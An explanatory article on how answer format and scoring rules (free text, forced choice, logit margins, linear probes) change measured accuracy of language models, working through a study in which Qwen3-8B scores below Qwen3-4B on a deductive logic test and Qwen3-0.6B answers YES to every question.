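# How answer format affects measured accuracy as language models grow

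## Ways of reading an answer from a language model

Researchers usually measure the abilities of a large language model, a neural network that predicts text, by giving it questions with known answers and counting how many it gets right. The count depends on the answer format, which may be free text, a single word, an option letter, or a field in a structured format such as JSON. It also depends on the rule that turns the model's output into a scored answer. Larger models generally do better on such tests, but *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) reports an 8-billion-parameter model that scored below a 4-billion-parameter model from the same family. Such a drop may mean that the larger model is worse at the task, or it may come from how the model's computation is turned into a score. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language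 models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) argues that a test score reflects the researcher's design choices as well as the model's capacities.

### From a question to a written answer

Software splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The language model passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which recalculates them. The lists at any layer are called the model's hidden states. From the last hidden state, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A logit can be any positive or negative number. A function called softmax converts the logits to probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results for all tokens.

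The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a toy vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

The program then picks a token, a step called decoding. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "all", so the same prompt produces the same text every time. The program can instead sample at random according to the probabilities, often after dividing the logits by a number called the temperature. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59. The program adds the chosen token to the text and runs the network again, repeating until the model produces a special end token. A fifty-token answer therefore requires fifty successive choices, each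 of which becomes part of the input to the next. To score the text, a program must also find the final answer in it, a step called answer extraction. The answer channel is the whole route from output probabilities, through decoding and written text, to the extracted answer.

Parameters are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. Model names often give the count, so a 4B model has about four billion parameters and Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion. "Larger" here means having more parameters. The amounts of training data and computation also affect performance, so the best way to compare sizes is within one family of models that differ in little else.

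A base model has learned only to predict text, from a very large collection of it. Developers turn it into an instruction-tuned model by training it further on instructions paired with suitable responses. Jurafsky and Martin describe an early model without this further training that was asked to translate "The small dog" into French and produced the English sentence "The small dog crossed the road." Any scoring rule would mark this answer wrong, but it is poor evidence about how well the model knows French.

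Researchers can also show a model what they want with few-shot examples, which are worked questions and answers placed before the real question. A prompt without them is zero-shot. The examples don't change the model's parameters. Jurafsky and Martin think they help mainly by demonstrating the task and the output format, since examples with wrong answers can still improve results.

### One question, five measurements

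In an invented example, a language model is asked, "Every parcel in the van has a label. The red parcel has no label. Is the red parcel in the van?" The prompt asks for exactly one word, YES or NO, and the right answer is NO. For the first token of its answer, the model assigns logits of 6.4 to "The", 6.0 to "YES" and 5.2 to "NO", and much lower logits to all other tokens. The probabilities of these three tokens are then about 0.51, 0.34 and 0.15.

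Under greedy decoding, the model writes "The red parcel must be somewhere else." Exact match, which accepts only the string NO, marks this wrong. A program that searches the text for YES or NO finds neither and records an unreadable answer. A judge, either a person or a second language model, interprets the sentence as NO and marks it right. Free-form accuracy is the share of questions a model gets right when it writes without restriction and a rule or judge scores the text, so the same responses can have different free-form accuracies depending on the scoring method.

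Scoring free text requires only the text, so it works even for closed models, which the public can reach only through a website or a programming interface. However, the answer can be hard to extract. A word search may miss an unusual phrasing, or pick up the "no" in "there is no way to tell". Some responses contain no valid answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) lists the main kinds: reasoning that supports one option and a conclusion that names another, an option letter next to the wording of a different option, refusals, irrelevant text, and responses that hit the length limit. A language model used as a judge handles varied wording better, but it can also report a final answer when the response didn't give one.

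Forced choice removes the extraction problem because the scorer looks only at a fixed set of answers and counts the one the model rates most probable. For the red parcel, the scorer compares 6.0 with 5.2 and selects YES, which is wrong, although a judge marked the model's written sentence right. The two results are consistent because forced choice stops at the first token, while the sentence includes several later tokens and the computation behind them.

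Forced choice requires the probabilities of the allowed answers. Anyone can get these from an open-weight model, whose developer has released the parameters, but only some commercial interfaces provide them. Forced choice also hides cases where the model would have used neither permitted word, for example when it put half of its probability on "The". The model can't reason in writing before it answers, and the method always produces an answer, so lucky guesses count toward the score.

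When an answer is longer than one token, a scorer can sum or average the log probabilities of its tokens, and the two methods may favor different answers. If "Lima" is a single token with a log probability of −2.0, and "Buenos Aires" is two tokens with −1.5 and −0.9, then "Lima" has the higher sum (−2.0 against −2.4) but "Buenos Aires" has the higher average (−1.2 against −2.0). Hu and Frank use the sum for one of their tasks and the average for another, where the options differ in length.

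The logit margin is the difference between the logits of two candidate answers, here 6.0 − 5.2 = 0.8 for YES over NO. Its sign gives the forced choice, and its size, which forced choice discards, shows how far the model was from switching. Log probabilities give the same margin, because softmax divides the exponentials of both logits by the same total. A single margin doesn't show whether 0.8 is high or low for this model. If the model leans towards YES on every question, 0.8 may be a low margin for it.

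That requires many questions. Suppose the model's margins are 2.9, 2.1 and 1.2 on three questions whose right answer is YES, and 1.5, 0.8 (the red parcel) and 0.3 on three whose right answer is NO. Every margin is above zero, so forced choice gives YES six times and scores 50%. Yet the margins are mostly higher on the YES questions. AUC ("area under the curve") measures this as the probability that a random positive case ranks above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Of the nine possible pairs of a YES question and a NO question, the YES question has the higher margin in eight (the exception is 1.2 against 1.5), so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

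Calculating AUC requires the margins and the right answers for the whole set. AUC ignores where the margins lie relative to the switching point, which makes it useful but also limits it, because this model still answers YES to every question. The threshold offset measures how far the average margin is from the switching point, in standard deviations of the margin. Here the average is 1.47 and the standard deviation is 0.85, so the offset is about 1.7. Moving the switching point from 0 to 1.0 would make five of the six answers right, but choosing the cut-off on the same questions used for scoring overstates the accuracy.

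*Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (2026) uses another form of margin, subtracting the log probability of the best wrong candidate from that of the right one and averaging over questions. This suits tests with more than two options. On a balanced yes/no test, however, averaging cancels out a general lean towards YES, so in the example the average margin looks good at 0.6 even though the model's forced choices are at chance.

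A probe is a simple classifier that bypasses the model's output. A researcher trains it on hidden states to predict some property, in this case whether the right answer is YES. The word goes back to Alain and Bengio, whom *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) credits with an influential early use of linear classifiers on a network's intermediate layers. Real hidden states have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but suppose the one for the red parcel has three: 1.0, −2.0 and 0.5. Training on other questions has given the probe the weights 0.5, 0.8 and −0.2 and a constant of 0.3. The weighted sum is 0.5 − 1.6 − 0.1 + 0.3 = −0.9, which the logistic formula converts into a probability of 0.29 for YES, so the probe's answer is NO.

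Villuri and colleagues point out that the logit margin is a weighted sum of the final hidden state, with weights fixed by the model's output layer. A probe can use different weights, an earlier layer and a different cut-off, so it may recover a distinction that is unclear in the margin. But the researcher needs a set of questions with known answers to train the probe, and access to the hidden states, which in practice means using a model with open weights.

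It is easy to read too much into probe results. The red parcel's question contains the word "no", and if most questions with the answer NO also contain it, a probe can score well by detecting that word. The accepted remedy, summarised in *Excess Separability* (2026), is to judge a probe only against a declared control, such as the same kind of probe trained on randomised labels. A failed probe is also weak evidence that the information is absent, because it may be present at another layer or in a form that a linear classifier cannot read. Even when a probe succeeds against a good control, the model may not use the information when it answers. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge care about drawing conclusions from the presence of information alone.

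### Unreadable answers and lucky guesses

Two pieces of arithmetic help in comparing scores from different formats. The first applies to free text when the scorer counts unreadable answers as wrong:

accuracy = (share of responses with a readable answer) × (accuracy among those responses)

Suppose a large model gives a readable answer to 900 of 1,000 questions and is right on 94% of those. Its overall accuracy is 0.90 × 0.94 = 0.846. A smaller model with 990 readable answers, 90% of them right, gets 0.99 × 0.90 = 0.891. The smaller model is more accurate overall despite being less accurate on readable answers. The 94% may overstate the large model's real ability, because the 100 unreadable responses could belong to the hardest questions. We can conclude from the counts only that a perfect reader of the text would have found between 846 and 946 right answers. Molfese and colleagues call the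 unreadable share the miss rate when answers are extracted by pattern matching, and a score published without it is hard to interpret.

The second formula corrects multiple-choice accuracy for guessing among k options:

corrected accuracy = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

The formula follows from a rough picture of test-taking in *ArchitectureIQ* (2026). The model is certain and right on a fraction a of the questions and picks at random from the k options on the rest, so its accuracy is a + (1 − a)/k. Solving for a gives the formula. A score of 70% becomes (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.60 with four options and 0.40 with two. A model that answers YES to everything on a balanced test drops from 50% to zero.

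The correction for guessing can reverse a comparison between formats. A model that scores 55% in free text and 60% in four-option forced choice seems to do better with options, but its corrected forced-choice score is about 47%. The correction cannot change the order of two models on the same test with the same number of options, because it applies the same increasing linear function to both scores. It also rests on a crude assumption, that a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among all the options. A model that rules out two of four options on every question and guesses between the other two scores 50%. Under the formula, this means it knows the answers to a third of the questions, although it is certain of none.

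### Falling scores as models grow

Inverse scaling means that performance falls as models grow. Non-monotone scaling means that performance rises over one range of sizes and falls over another. Both terms describe a set of models on a particular measure, and the same models may show a different trend on another measure. In the following invented results, four models from one family answer the same yes/no questions.

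| Model size | Forced-choice accuracy | Readable free-text answers | Accuracy among readable | Free-form accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 62% | 99% | 62% | 61% |
| 3B | 79% | 98% | 80% | 78% |
| 9B | 88% | 84% | 88% | 74% |
| 27B | 93% | 72% | 94% | 68% |

Forced-choice accuracy rises with each increase in model size. Free-form accuracy rises from 1B to 3B and then falls, so a researcher who tested only models of 3B and larger would have called it inverse scaling. The drop in readable answers accounts for the whole decline.

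The number of questions also matters. With 200 questions per model, the drop from 78% to 74% is smaller than its standard error of about 4.3 percentage points, so chance alone could easily produce it. With 2,000 questions, the standard error is about 1.4 points, and the same drop is hard to attribute to chance.

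## Logic checks on which an 8B model scores below a 4B model

Villuri and colleagues tested models from Qwen3, Alibaba's open-weight family, on whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. When answering in free text, the 4B model got 93.2% of 1,200 questions right and the 8B model got 84.8%. Under forced choice, the 8B model scored slightly higher than the 4B model on the same questions.

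### Valid and altered conclusions

The questions come from proofs that Zhou, Wang and colleagues built for *The Geometry of Reasoning* (2025), a study of how a model's hidden states change as it reads an argument. They had GPT-5 write 30 abstract proofs of 8 to 16 steps and restate each one in 20 topics. In a nine-step proof about weather, the premises are that converging moisture brings thunderclouds, thunderclouds bring heavy rain, a cold front lowers the temperature wherever it passes, moisture is converging over the city, and a cold front is passing the airport. It follows that heavy rain occurs and temperatures drop at the airport. The finance version has the same structure, with loans and Treasury bonds in place of clouds and cold fronts.

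The 30 structures, each written in 20 topics, give 600 English proofs. Villuri and colleagues made two questions from each proof, one with the true conclusion and one with a false version, called a foil. The prompt lists the numbered premises, gives the candidate conclusion and asks whether it follows by deduction. It ends with "Answer with exactly one word: YES or NO", and YES is correct for half the questions.

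Each foil changes the meaning of the true conclusion with a single edit. In 527 of the 600 foils, the edit reverses a statement. For example, the weather proof would end with temperatures not dropping at the airport. Another 46 replace part of the conclusion with something else the premises mention. The other 27 swap parts between the two halves of the conclusion. In one, the true conclusion is that an application builds successfully and a module counts as tested, while in the foil the module builds successfully and the application counts as tested. A language model wrote the foils under fixed rules, and an independent check examined whether each foil was grammatical, contained only one edit and did not follow from the premises.

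Because 88% of the foils were made by reversing a statement, a model could do well by noticing that a conclusion sounds odd, without using the premises. Villuri and colleagues tested this on the 0.6B model with probes. A probe reached an AUC of 0.962 when the model had read the right premises, 0.828 with premises from another question, and 0.817 with none. They also generated 503 extra foils by mechanical rules, in case the first set carried traces of the language model that wrote it. For the extra foils that swap the roles of two things but keep the same words, the AUC fell from 0.915 with the premises to 0.592 without them. A model can therefore pass much of the main test without deduction. This can't explain a gap between two formats on identical questions, but it limits how well any of the scores measure logical ability.

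The probes in the main comparison are logistic regressions on the hidden state at one layer and one token position. Villuri and colleagues trained each probe on 29 proof structures and tested it on the thirtieth, repeating this until every structure had been the test. A probe therefore couldn't succeed by memorising which conclusions belong to a structure it had seen in training. They read the hidden state at the answer token for the 0.6B model and at the last token of the prompt for the 4B and 8B models, so only the two larger models' probe scores come from the same position.

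### Results at three sizes

| Measure | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form accuracy | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Forced-choice accuracy | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Margin AUC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe AUC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Responses with YES / NO / neither | 1,200 / 0 / 0 | 618 / 582 / 0 | 614 / 473 / 113 |
| Margins that favour YES | 1,200 | about 558 | about 637 |

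The 0.6B model wrote YES every time because all its margins favoured YES, although those margins ranked valid conclusions above foils fairly well. Between 4B and 8B, free-form accuracy is the only one of the four scores that falls. The margin AUC and probe AUC barely change, so neither suggests that the larger model is worse at telling valid conclusions from foils. Both are close to their maximum of 1, which leaves little room to detect an improvement.

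Villuri and colleagues point out that the steps from the final hidden state to the margin and then to the forced choice can lose information about the right answer but cannot add any. This argument doesn't apply to free text, because the model does more computation with each token it writes, which can raise or lower its accuracy. The 4B model did slightly better in free text than under forced choice, answering about ten more questions correctly.

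The 4B model's written answers and margins disagree more often than that small difference suggests. The model wrote YES 618 times, but only about 558 of its margins favoured YES, so the two must conflict on at least about 60 questions. There would be no conflicts if the program had always taken the most probable token and that token had always been exactly YES or NO. Perhaps the model sometimes began with a variant such as "Yes", which has its own logit, or the two measurements used different settings. Either way, the 8B model's unreadable responses are not the only difference between the free-form and forced-choice scores.

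### The 113 responses without an answer

Of the 8B model's 1,200 responses, 113 contain neither YES nor NO, and Villuri and colleagues scored them all as wrong. Of the other 1,087, 93.7% are correct. The reported accuracy over all 1,200 responses is 84.8%, and 1,018 is the only number of correct answers that fits both percentages.

If none of the 113 responses gave a correct answer in other words, the 8B model's accuracy would stay at 84.8%. If all of them did, it would rise to 94.3% (1,131/1,200). The 8B model would match the 4B model if about 100 of the 113 were correct, so these responses could account for the whole gap. It would score higher than the 4B model only if nearly all of them were correct.

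The comparison on readable responses is also uneven, because the 8B model's 93.7% excludes 113 questions, possibly the hardest, while the 4B model's 93.2% includes them. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of labelled documents, includes a fairer comparison. Mistral 7B, one of the models used in the audit, gave unreadable replies on 2,771 of 38,377 documents. The auditors repeated their comparison of three prompts using only the documents on which all three had produced a readable reply. Mistral's accuracy rose by about three points on each prompt, and the order of the prompts stayed the same. The equivalent here would be to score the 4B model only on the 1,087 questions that the 8B model answered readably.

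Forced choice gives some indirect evidence about the 113 unreadable responses. Its 94.3% accuracy corresponds to 1,131 or 1,132 right answers, which is 113 or 114 more than the free-form total. If forced choice had agreed with the text on every readable response, it would have to be right on all 113 unreadable ones. That is unlikely, because the model gets about 6% of the others wrong, and at that rate we would expect about seven errors. More plausibly, forced choice got most of the 113 right and also corrected some of the readable answers. If the 113 responses, properly interpreted, were as accurate as the rest, the 8B model would have about 1,124 right answers in free text, or 93.7%, which is almost the same as the 4B model's score.

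This estimate assumes that the missing answers would have agreed with the first-token margin about as often as elsewhere. The 4B results make this uncertain, along with any guess about whether the missing answers were YES or NO. If the 8B model's text and margins agreed on all the readable responses, then 23 of the missing answers leaned towards YES and 90 towards NO. This would fit a model that tends to write an explanation when it rejects a conclusion. But if its text favoured YES on 60 more questions than its margins did, as in the 4B model, the split would be 83 towards YES and 30 towards NO.

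### Possible causes of the missing answers

Villuri and colleagues attribute the missing answers to "instruction drift", meaning that the 8B model strayed from the instruction to answer in one word. Their main text includes none of the 113 responses, and it does not state the token limit for the ordinary free-form runs or the reasoning-mode setting. The decoding and scoring rules are in a supplement. The count of missing answers supports the claim that something went wrong between the margin and the scored answer, but it does not identify the cause.

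Results on IFEval count against the idea that larger Qwen3 models are generally worse at following instructions, though the 8B model could still have trouble with this particular prompt. IFEval has 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as avoiding commas or writing a certain number of words. In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) ran it with the models' reasoning mode off and always took the most probable token. The 8B model met all the requirements on 75.1% of prompts and the 4B model on 73.0%. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives 83.0% and 81.2% for the same test. A two-point lead on 541 prompts is too small to show that the 8B model follows instructions better.

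The token limit may matter as much as the instruction. Suppose the 8B model sometimes goes through the premises for a few sentences before giving its verdict. With a limit of ten tokens, the program would cut the response off before the verdict and record a missing answer. With a limit of 500, the same habit might not affect the score. Some evidence suggests that Qwen3 models write this way. They have a thinking mode, in which they write out reasoning before the answer, and a non-thinking mode, which is supposed to skip it. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to check non-thinking responses to mathematics and science questions, and it found written reasoning in 92% to 100% of them.

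However, Wang and colleagues found leaked reasoning in the 4B and 14B models as well as the 8B. On one set of competition problems, the 4B model used words that signal reconsideration, such as "wait", 672 times and the 8B model 24 times. On a set of science questions, the 8B model used slightly more of them. The paper's example prompt also asks the model to reason step by step rather than answer in one word. Leaked reasoning could explain why a response has no verdict, but these results don't suggest that it would occur at 8B and never at 4B.

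Another possibility is that thinking mode, which is on by default, was left on by accident. Qwen, the team that develops the models, warns in the 8B model's documentation that always taking the most probable token can harm performance in this mode. But the 0.6B and 4B models gave a readable answer to every question, so any such mistake probably affected only the 8B run. Long reasoning can also produce readable answers. When Villuri and colleagues gave the 0.6B model 2,048 tokens for extended reasoning, only four of its 1,200 responses lacked a YES or NO, and its accuracy rose to 90.2%.

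The scoring rule could also be responsible for the 8B model's lower score. It would treat a response such as "The conclusion does not follow" as a missing answer, like the sentence about the red parcel, even though the verdict is clear. A case-sensitive rule might also reject "No".

Finally, the model may not have given a definite answer. *AMEL* (2026), a study of yes/no judgments by language models, found no readable yes or no in 7.1% of 84,088 responses. The rate was 28.4% for Qwen3 30B, which often gave conditional replies beginning with phrases like "This depends on". *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that in 19.2% of GPT-5's responses to multiple-choice statistics exams, the model worked through the problem and then concluded that no definite answer was possible. If the 113 responses are like these, no extraction rule could find a verdict in them, and scoring them as wrong would be reasonable.

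Tests could distinguish these explanations. A longer token limit would recover answers that the program cut off, and a human reader would recover clear verdicts phrased outside the required format. Neither would help where the model refused to decide. Reading the 113 responses would probably settle most of the question, and other researchers can generate new responses because Qwen3's weights are public.

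### Sampling error and the single prompt

Forced-choice accuracy rises from 92.3% to 94.3%, a difference of 24 questions out of 1,200. If we treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of their difference is about 1.0 percentage point, so the rise is about two standard errors. But both models answered the same questions, so the standard error depends on how many errors they share. The 4B model made about 92 errors and the 8B model about 68. If the 4B model also missed every question the 8B model missed, the standard error would be only 0.4 points. If they shared no errors, it would be slightly above 1.0.

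These figures hold only if the questions are independent. But each proof structure supplies 40 questions, and a model that does badly on a structure in one topic may do badly on it in the others. If we assume a correlation of 0.05 between questions with the same structure, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 39 × 0.05 = 2.95, and the standard error rises from 1.0 point to about 1.7. The two-point rise is then little more than one standard error. Villuri and colleagues allow for this clustering in their intervals for AUC, but they give no intervals for the accuracies in their main comparison of model sizes. It is therefore safer to conclude that accuracy does not fall under forced choice than that it rises.

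The free-form score falls much more, by 8.4 points. The standard error is about 1.3 points on the simple calculation and 2.2 with the same allowance for clustering, so chance is unlikely to explain the fall. But the clustering could be stronger than that allowance assumes. All 113 missing answers could come from three of the 30 structures, in which case the fall would reflect a problem with a few proofs and might disappear with a different selection.

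The fall in free-form accuracy from 4B to 8B was measured on one pair of models, with one prompt wording and one task, so more questions of the same kind wouldn't show whether it is typical of larger models. Villuri and colleagues also used a second task, about positions on a grid, but report its results only for the 0.6B and 1.7B models. They didn't test the larger Qwen3 models, so it is unknown whether free-form accuracy recovers at 14B or 32B.

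Another prompt could easily widen, close or reverse the gap between the two models. Across 18 versions of the prompt that varied the phrasing, the answer words and the order of the options, the 4B model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 10.7 points, which is more than the whole gap between the two models in free text. *The Wording Effect* (2026) also found that rewording benchmark questions without changing their meaning shifts the scores of several models, including Qwen3-8B.

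In Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the 8B model scored higher than the 4B model on 21 of 23 tests in non-thinking mode. One of the two exceptions was ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, where the 8B model scored 26.7% and the 4B model 35.2%. With thinking on, the 8B model scored higher, at 84.8% against 81.0%. Its weakness on logic in non-thinking mode may therefore extend beyond the task of Villuri and colleagues. But the published scores don't separate wrong solutions from missing ones, so we can't tell from them whether the 8B model scored lower on both tasks for the same reason.

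### Answers read from the margin

Villuri and colleagues also scored the 8B model by applying an adjusted cut-off to its margins. They chose the cut-off on 29 structures and tested it on the thirtieth, holding out each structure in turn as they had with the probes. This gave an accuracy of 94.2%, with no answers missing, because every question has a margin.

The 8B model's gain from 85% to 94% comes entirely from reading the margin in place of the text. In their summary, the gain is attributed to the adjusted cut-off, but ordinary forced choice, with the cut-off at zero, already gives 94.3%. Setting the cut-off at the median margin, which uses the fact that half the conclusions are valid, gives 94.7%. The scores of 94%, 94.3% and 94.7% are within about six questions of one another, too few to show that any of the methods is better. For the 0.6B model, however, an adjusted cut-off raises accuracy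 from 50% to 81%.

None of this changes what the 8B model writes. A person who asked it the same questions in a chat window would still get a response without YES or NO about 9% of the time. If the logits are available and the possible answers are known in advance, a developer could hide the text and display the verdict from the margin instead. The user would then always get a verdict but would lose any explanation in the text. A response without YES or NO may still be useful, depending on its wording. "The conclusion does not follow" answers the question, even though the scorer marks it wrong, but a response that stops halfway through the premises gives the user no answer.

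## A 0.6B model that answers YES to every question

Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest of the three models, answered YES to all 1,200 questions and so scored exactly 50%. It also answered YES to all 503 extra foils that Villuri and colleagues had made by mechanical rules. Reversing the order of the two options made no difference.

Negating the question got the model to write NO 40 times. NO was now the right answer for a valid conclusion and YES for a foil, but 32 of the 40 NO answers were for foils, and accuracy fell to 38%. (The figures agree if this test used 200 questions.) Answers unrelated to validity would have scored about 50%, so the model's answers carried some information about validity, but with YES and NO swapped.

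The logit margins, with their AUC of 0.887, contain much more of this information.

### The answer as the sign of one number

The model's output layer has a list of weights for each token in the vocabulary. To get a token's logit, the model multiplies each number in the final hidden state h by the matching weight and adds up the products. For a question x, the margin between YES and NO is therefore

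m(x) = w(YES)·h(x) − w(NO)·h(x) = u·h(x), where u = w(YES) − w(NO)

The forced choice is the sign of m(x), positive for YES and negative for NO.

The invented red parcel question had the hidden state h = (1.0, −2.0, 0.5). If the weights are (3.0, −1.0, 2.0) for YES and (2.6, −0.9, 1.6) for NO, the logits are 6.0 and 5.2, as before. Subtracting the NO weights from the YES weights gives u = (0.4, −0.1, 0.4), and u·h = 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.8, which is also the difference between the logits.

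The weights in u are the same for every question, and the answer always switches at a margin of zero. Forced choice can therefore fail in two ways even when the hidden state separates valid conclusions from foils. The weights may capture little of the difference, or they may capture it but leave all the margins on the same side of zero.

The second problem is the main one in the 0.6B model. Its threshold offset is +4.6. In a normal distribution, only about two values in a million fall 4.6 or more standard deviations below the average, so 1,200 questions would almost certainly produce no NO answers. The best cut-off for this model is 2.93 logits. If that is close to the average margin, one standard deviation is about 0.63 logits. YES is then about 19 times as probable as NO on a typical question, and still about ten times as probable on a question one standard deviation lower.

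### How much a better cut-off can recover

With the cut-off at 2.93, accuracy rises from 50% to 81.0%. A calculation that Villuri and colleagues do not make shows that this is about the highest accuracy the model's ranking allows. It assumes that the margins of valid conclusions and of foils are each normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and that half the conclusions are valid.

The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations of either group, is d. In signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes/no judgments, d is the sensitivity and the position of the cut-off is the criterion. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies the same two measures to language models that must decide when to act.

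We first calculate d from the AUC. If we draw one valid conclusion and one foil at random, the difference between their margins is normal, with a mean of d and a standard deviation of √2. The AUC is the probability that this difference is positive, so AUC = Φ(d/√2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. An AUC of 0.887 gives d/√2 = 1.21 and d = 1.71. Villuri and colleagues measured the separation directly and got 1.72.

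The best cut-off lies halfway between the two averages, d/2 from each. The share of each group on the correct side is Φ(d/2), which is 80.4% for d = 1.71 and 80.5% for d = 1.72. The measured 81.0% amounts to only about six more correct answers.

The assumption of equal standard deviations matters little here. *Parsimonious estimation of signal detection models from confidence ratings* gives a formula for the AUC when they differ. If the standard deviation were 50% larger for valid conclusions than for foils, an AUC of 0.887 would allow a best accuracy of about 81.5%. Assuming normal distributions is less safe. For the 4B model, normal distributions with the measured separation of 3.74 would give an AUC of 0.996, but the actual AUC is 0.979.

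### Miscalibration, misalignment and absence

When a model answers no more accurately than chance, Villuri and colleagues distinguish three possible causes by comparing the AUC of its margins with the AUC of a probe.

| Cause | Margin AUC | Probe AUC | Predicted remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | High | High | Move the cut-off |
| Misalignment | About 0.5 | High | Use the hidden states |
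| Absence | Low | Low | None |

If the problem is miscalibration, the margins rank the questions well but all lie on one side of zero. If it is misalignment, the hidden states contain the answer but the output weights don't extract it. If it is absence, a linear probe recovers little more information about the answer than the margin provides.

The 0.6B model's errors come mostly from miscalibration, with some misalignment. A better cut-off raises its accuracy from 50% to 81.0%, and a probe reaches 89.8%. The probe's AUC is 0.964, and the 95% interval for the gap between the probe's AUC and the margin's is 0.057 to 0.096. The class separation is 2.28 along the probe's direction and 1.72 along the model's own.

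None of the three categories fits a margin AUC well below 0.5, which means the model ranks questions in reverse. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, argues that a misplaced cut-off can't cause this, because it shifts every margin by the same amount. He compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions, in one test asking whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. The base versions of OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B almost always answered "False", which resembles the 0.6B model's constant YES. Probes separated the true and false statements perfectly, but Laubrock's sensitivity figures for the models' own answers, 0.80 and −0.88, correspond to AUCs of only about 0.71 and 0.27.

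A new cut-off would help OLMo 2 somewhat and Apertus not at all. Laubrock also trained a probe on statements without "not" and found that it ranked the negated ones in reverse in both models. The models may therefore have answered based on whether the city and the country belonged together, with "not" having little effect, although he didn't check this statement by statement. Both cases are closer to misalignment than to miscalibration, and they show that a model that always gives the same answer doesn't necessarily rank the statements well.

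### An ant on a grid

Villuri and colleagues built a second task to see what results their method gives when a model can't solve the problem. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and follows instructions such as "move 3 units left". The prompt then proposes a final position, such as (−3, 2), and the model must decide whether it is right. Every false position is the true endpoint of another path with the same number of steps, so the position alone doesn't reveal the answer. A probe given only the proposed position had an AUC of 0.500.

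The 0.6B model again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six steps, the margin AUC was 0.538 and the probe AUC was 0.581. Villuri and colleagues classify this as absence, though their method has no fixed boundary between low and high AUCs. The label is a little strong, because the probe was clearly above chance if the questions were independent. With 1,600 questions, the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 is about 0.014.

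On paths of two or three steps, the margin AUC was 0.587 and the probe AUC was 0.704. Under the normal assumption, the best possible cut-off on those margins would give only about 56% accuracy, against about 65% for the probe. Moving the cut-off would help little, so the results on short paths look more like misalignment than miscalibration. The 1.7B model's results on the maze task fit miscalibration better, because its margin AUC was 0.799 and a fitted cut-off raised its accuracy from 52.5% to 70.9%.

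The prediction that no remedy works in a case of absence can apply only to methods that use what the model has already computed. Written reasoning lets the model track the ant one move at a time, but Villuri and colleagues don't report testing it.

### Offsets across 120 prompts

The offset depends on the prompt as well as the model. Villuri and colleagues tested five models from three families, including Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini and Hugging Face's SmolLM2-1.7B. They tested each model with three phrasings of the question, four pairs of answer labels and two option orders, for 120 configurations in total. In the 90 configurations whose labels were meaningful words such as YES and NO, the rank correlation between the size of the offset and accuracy was −0.93, and accuracy was at chance for every model beyond an offset of about 2. Changing the wording could switch the same model from answering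 YES to everything to answering NO to everything.

Much of this pattern follows from arithmetic. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a model of human recognition memory and gives its equal-variance formulas for the share of YES answers in each group. On a balanced test, these give an accuracy of ½[Φ(d/2 − c) + Φ(d/2 + c)], where c is the distance from the cut-off to the midpoint between the groups. The table shows this accuracy for two levels of ranking ability, with c converted to the threshold offset.

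| Threshold offset | Accuracy if AUC is 0.887 | Accuracy if AUC is 0.979 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 85% |
| 1 | 65% | 69% |
| 2 | 52% | 51% |
| 4.6 | 50% | 50% |

We should therefore expect a strong correlation if the AUC stays about the same from prompt to prompt. It did for Phi-3.5-mini, with AUCs between 0.954 and 0.968 over 18 configurations. For the 4B model, fitting a cut-off for each prompt reduced the standard deviation of accuracy from 10.7 points to 2.2. SmolLM2 fits this pattern less well because its ranking changed about as much as its accuracy, with accuracy ranging from 50% to 71% and margin AUC from 0.60 to 0.82.

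A cut-off fitted under one phrasing gave 77% to 83% accuracy under phrasings with a similar offset, but only 63% to 75% where the offsets differed by about 2. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, found even less transfer with 12 open-weight models. They corrected each answer option by subtracting its average log probability, estimated from 100 questions. This raised the accuracy of the base Llama 3.1 8B from 59.0% to 87.9% on one set of yes/no questions. But a correction moved to another prompt or model kept at least 80% of its benefit in only about 10% of cases.

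Not all models lean towards YES. Bhatt and Ivanova found a moderate lean towards "No" on yes/no questions, and *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports strong leans in both directions, depending on the model.

### Letters that reverse the ranking

In the other 30 configurations, the model had to answer with an arbitrary letter, B if the premises supported the conclusion and A if they didn't. With one of the two option orders, the 4B model had a margin AUC of 0.03, so the foil had the higher margin for "supported" in 97% of pairs.

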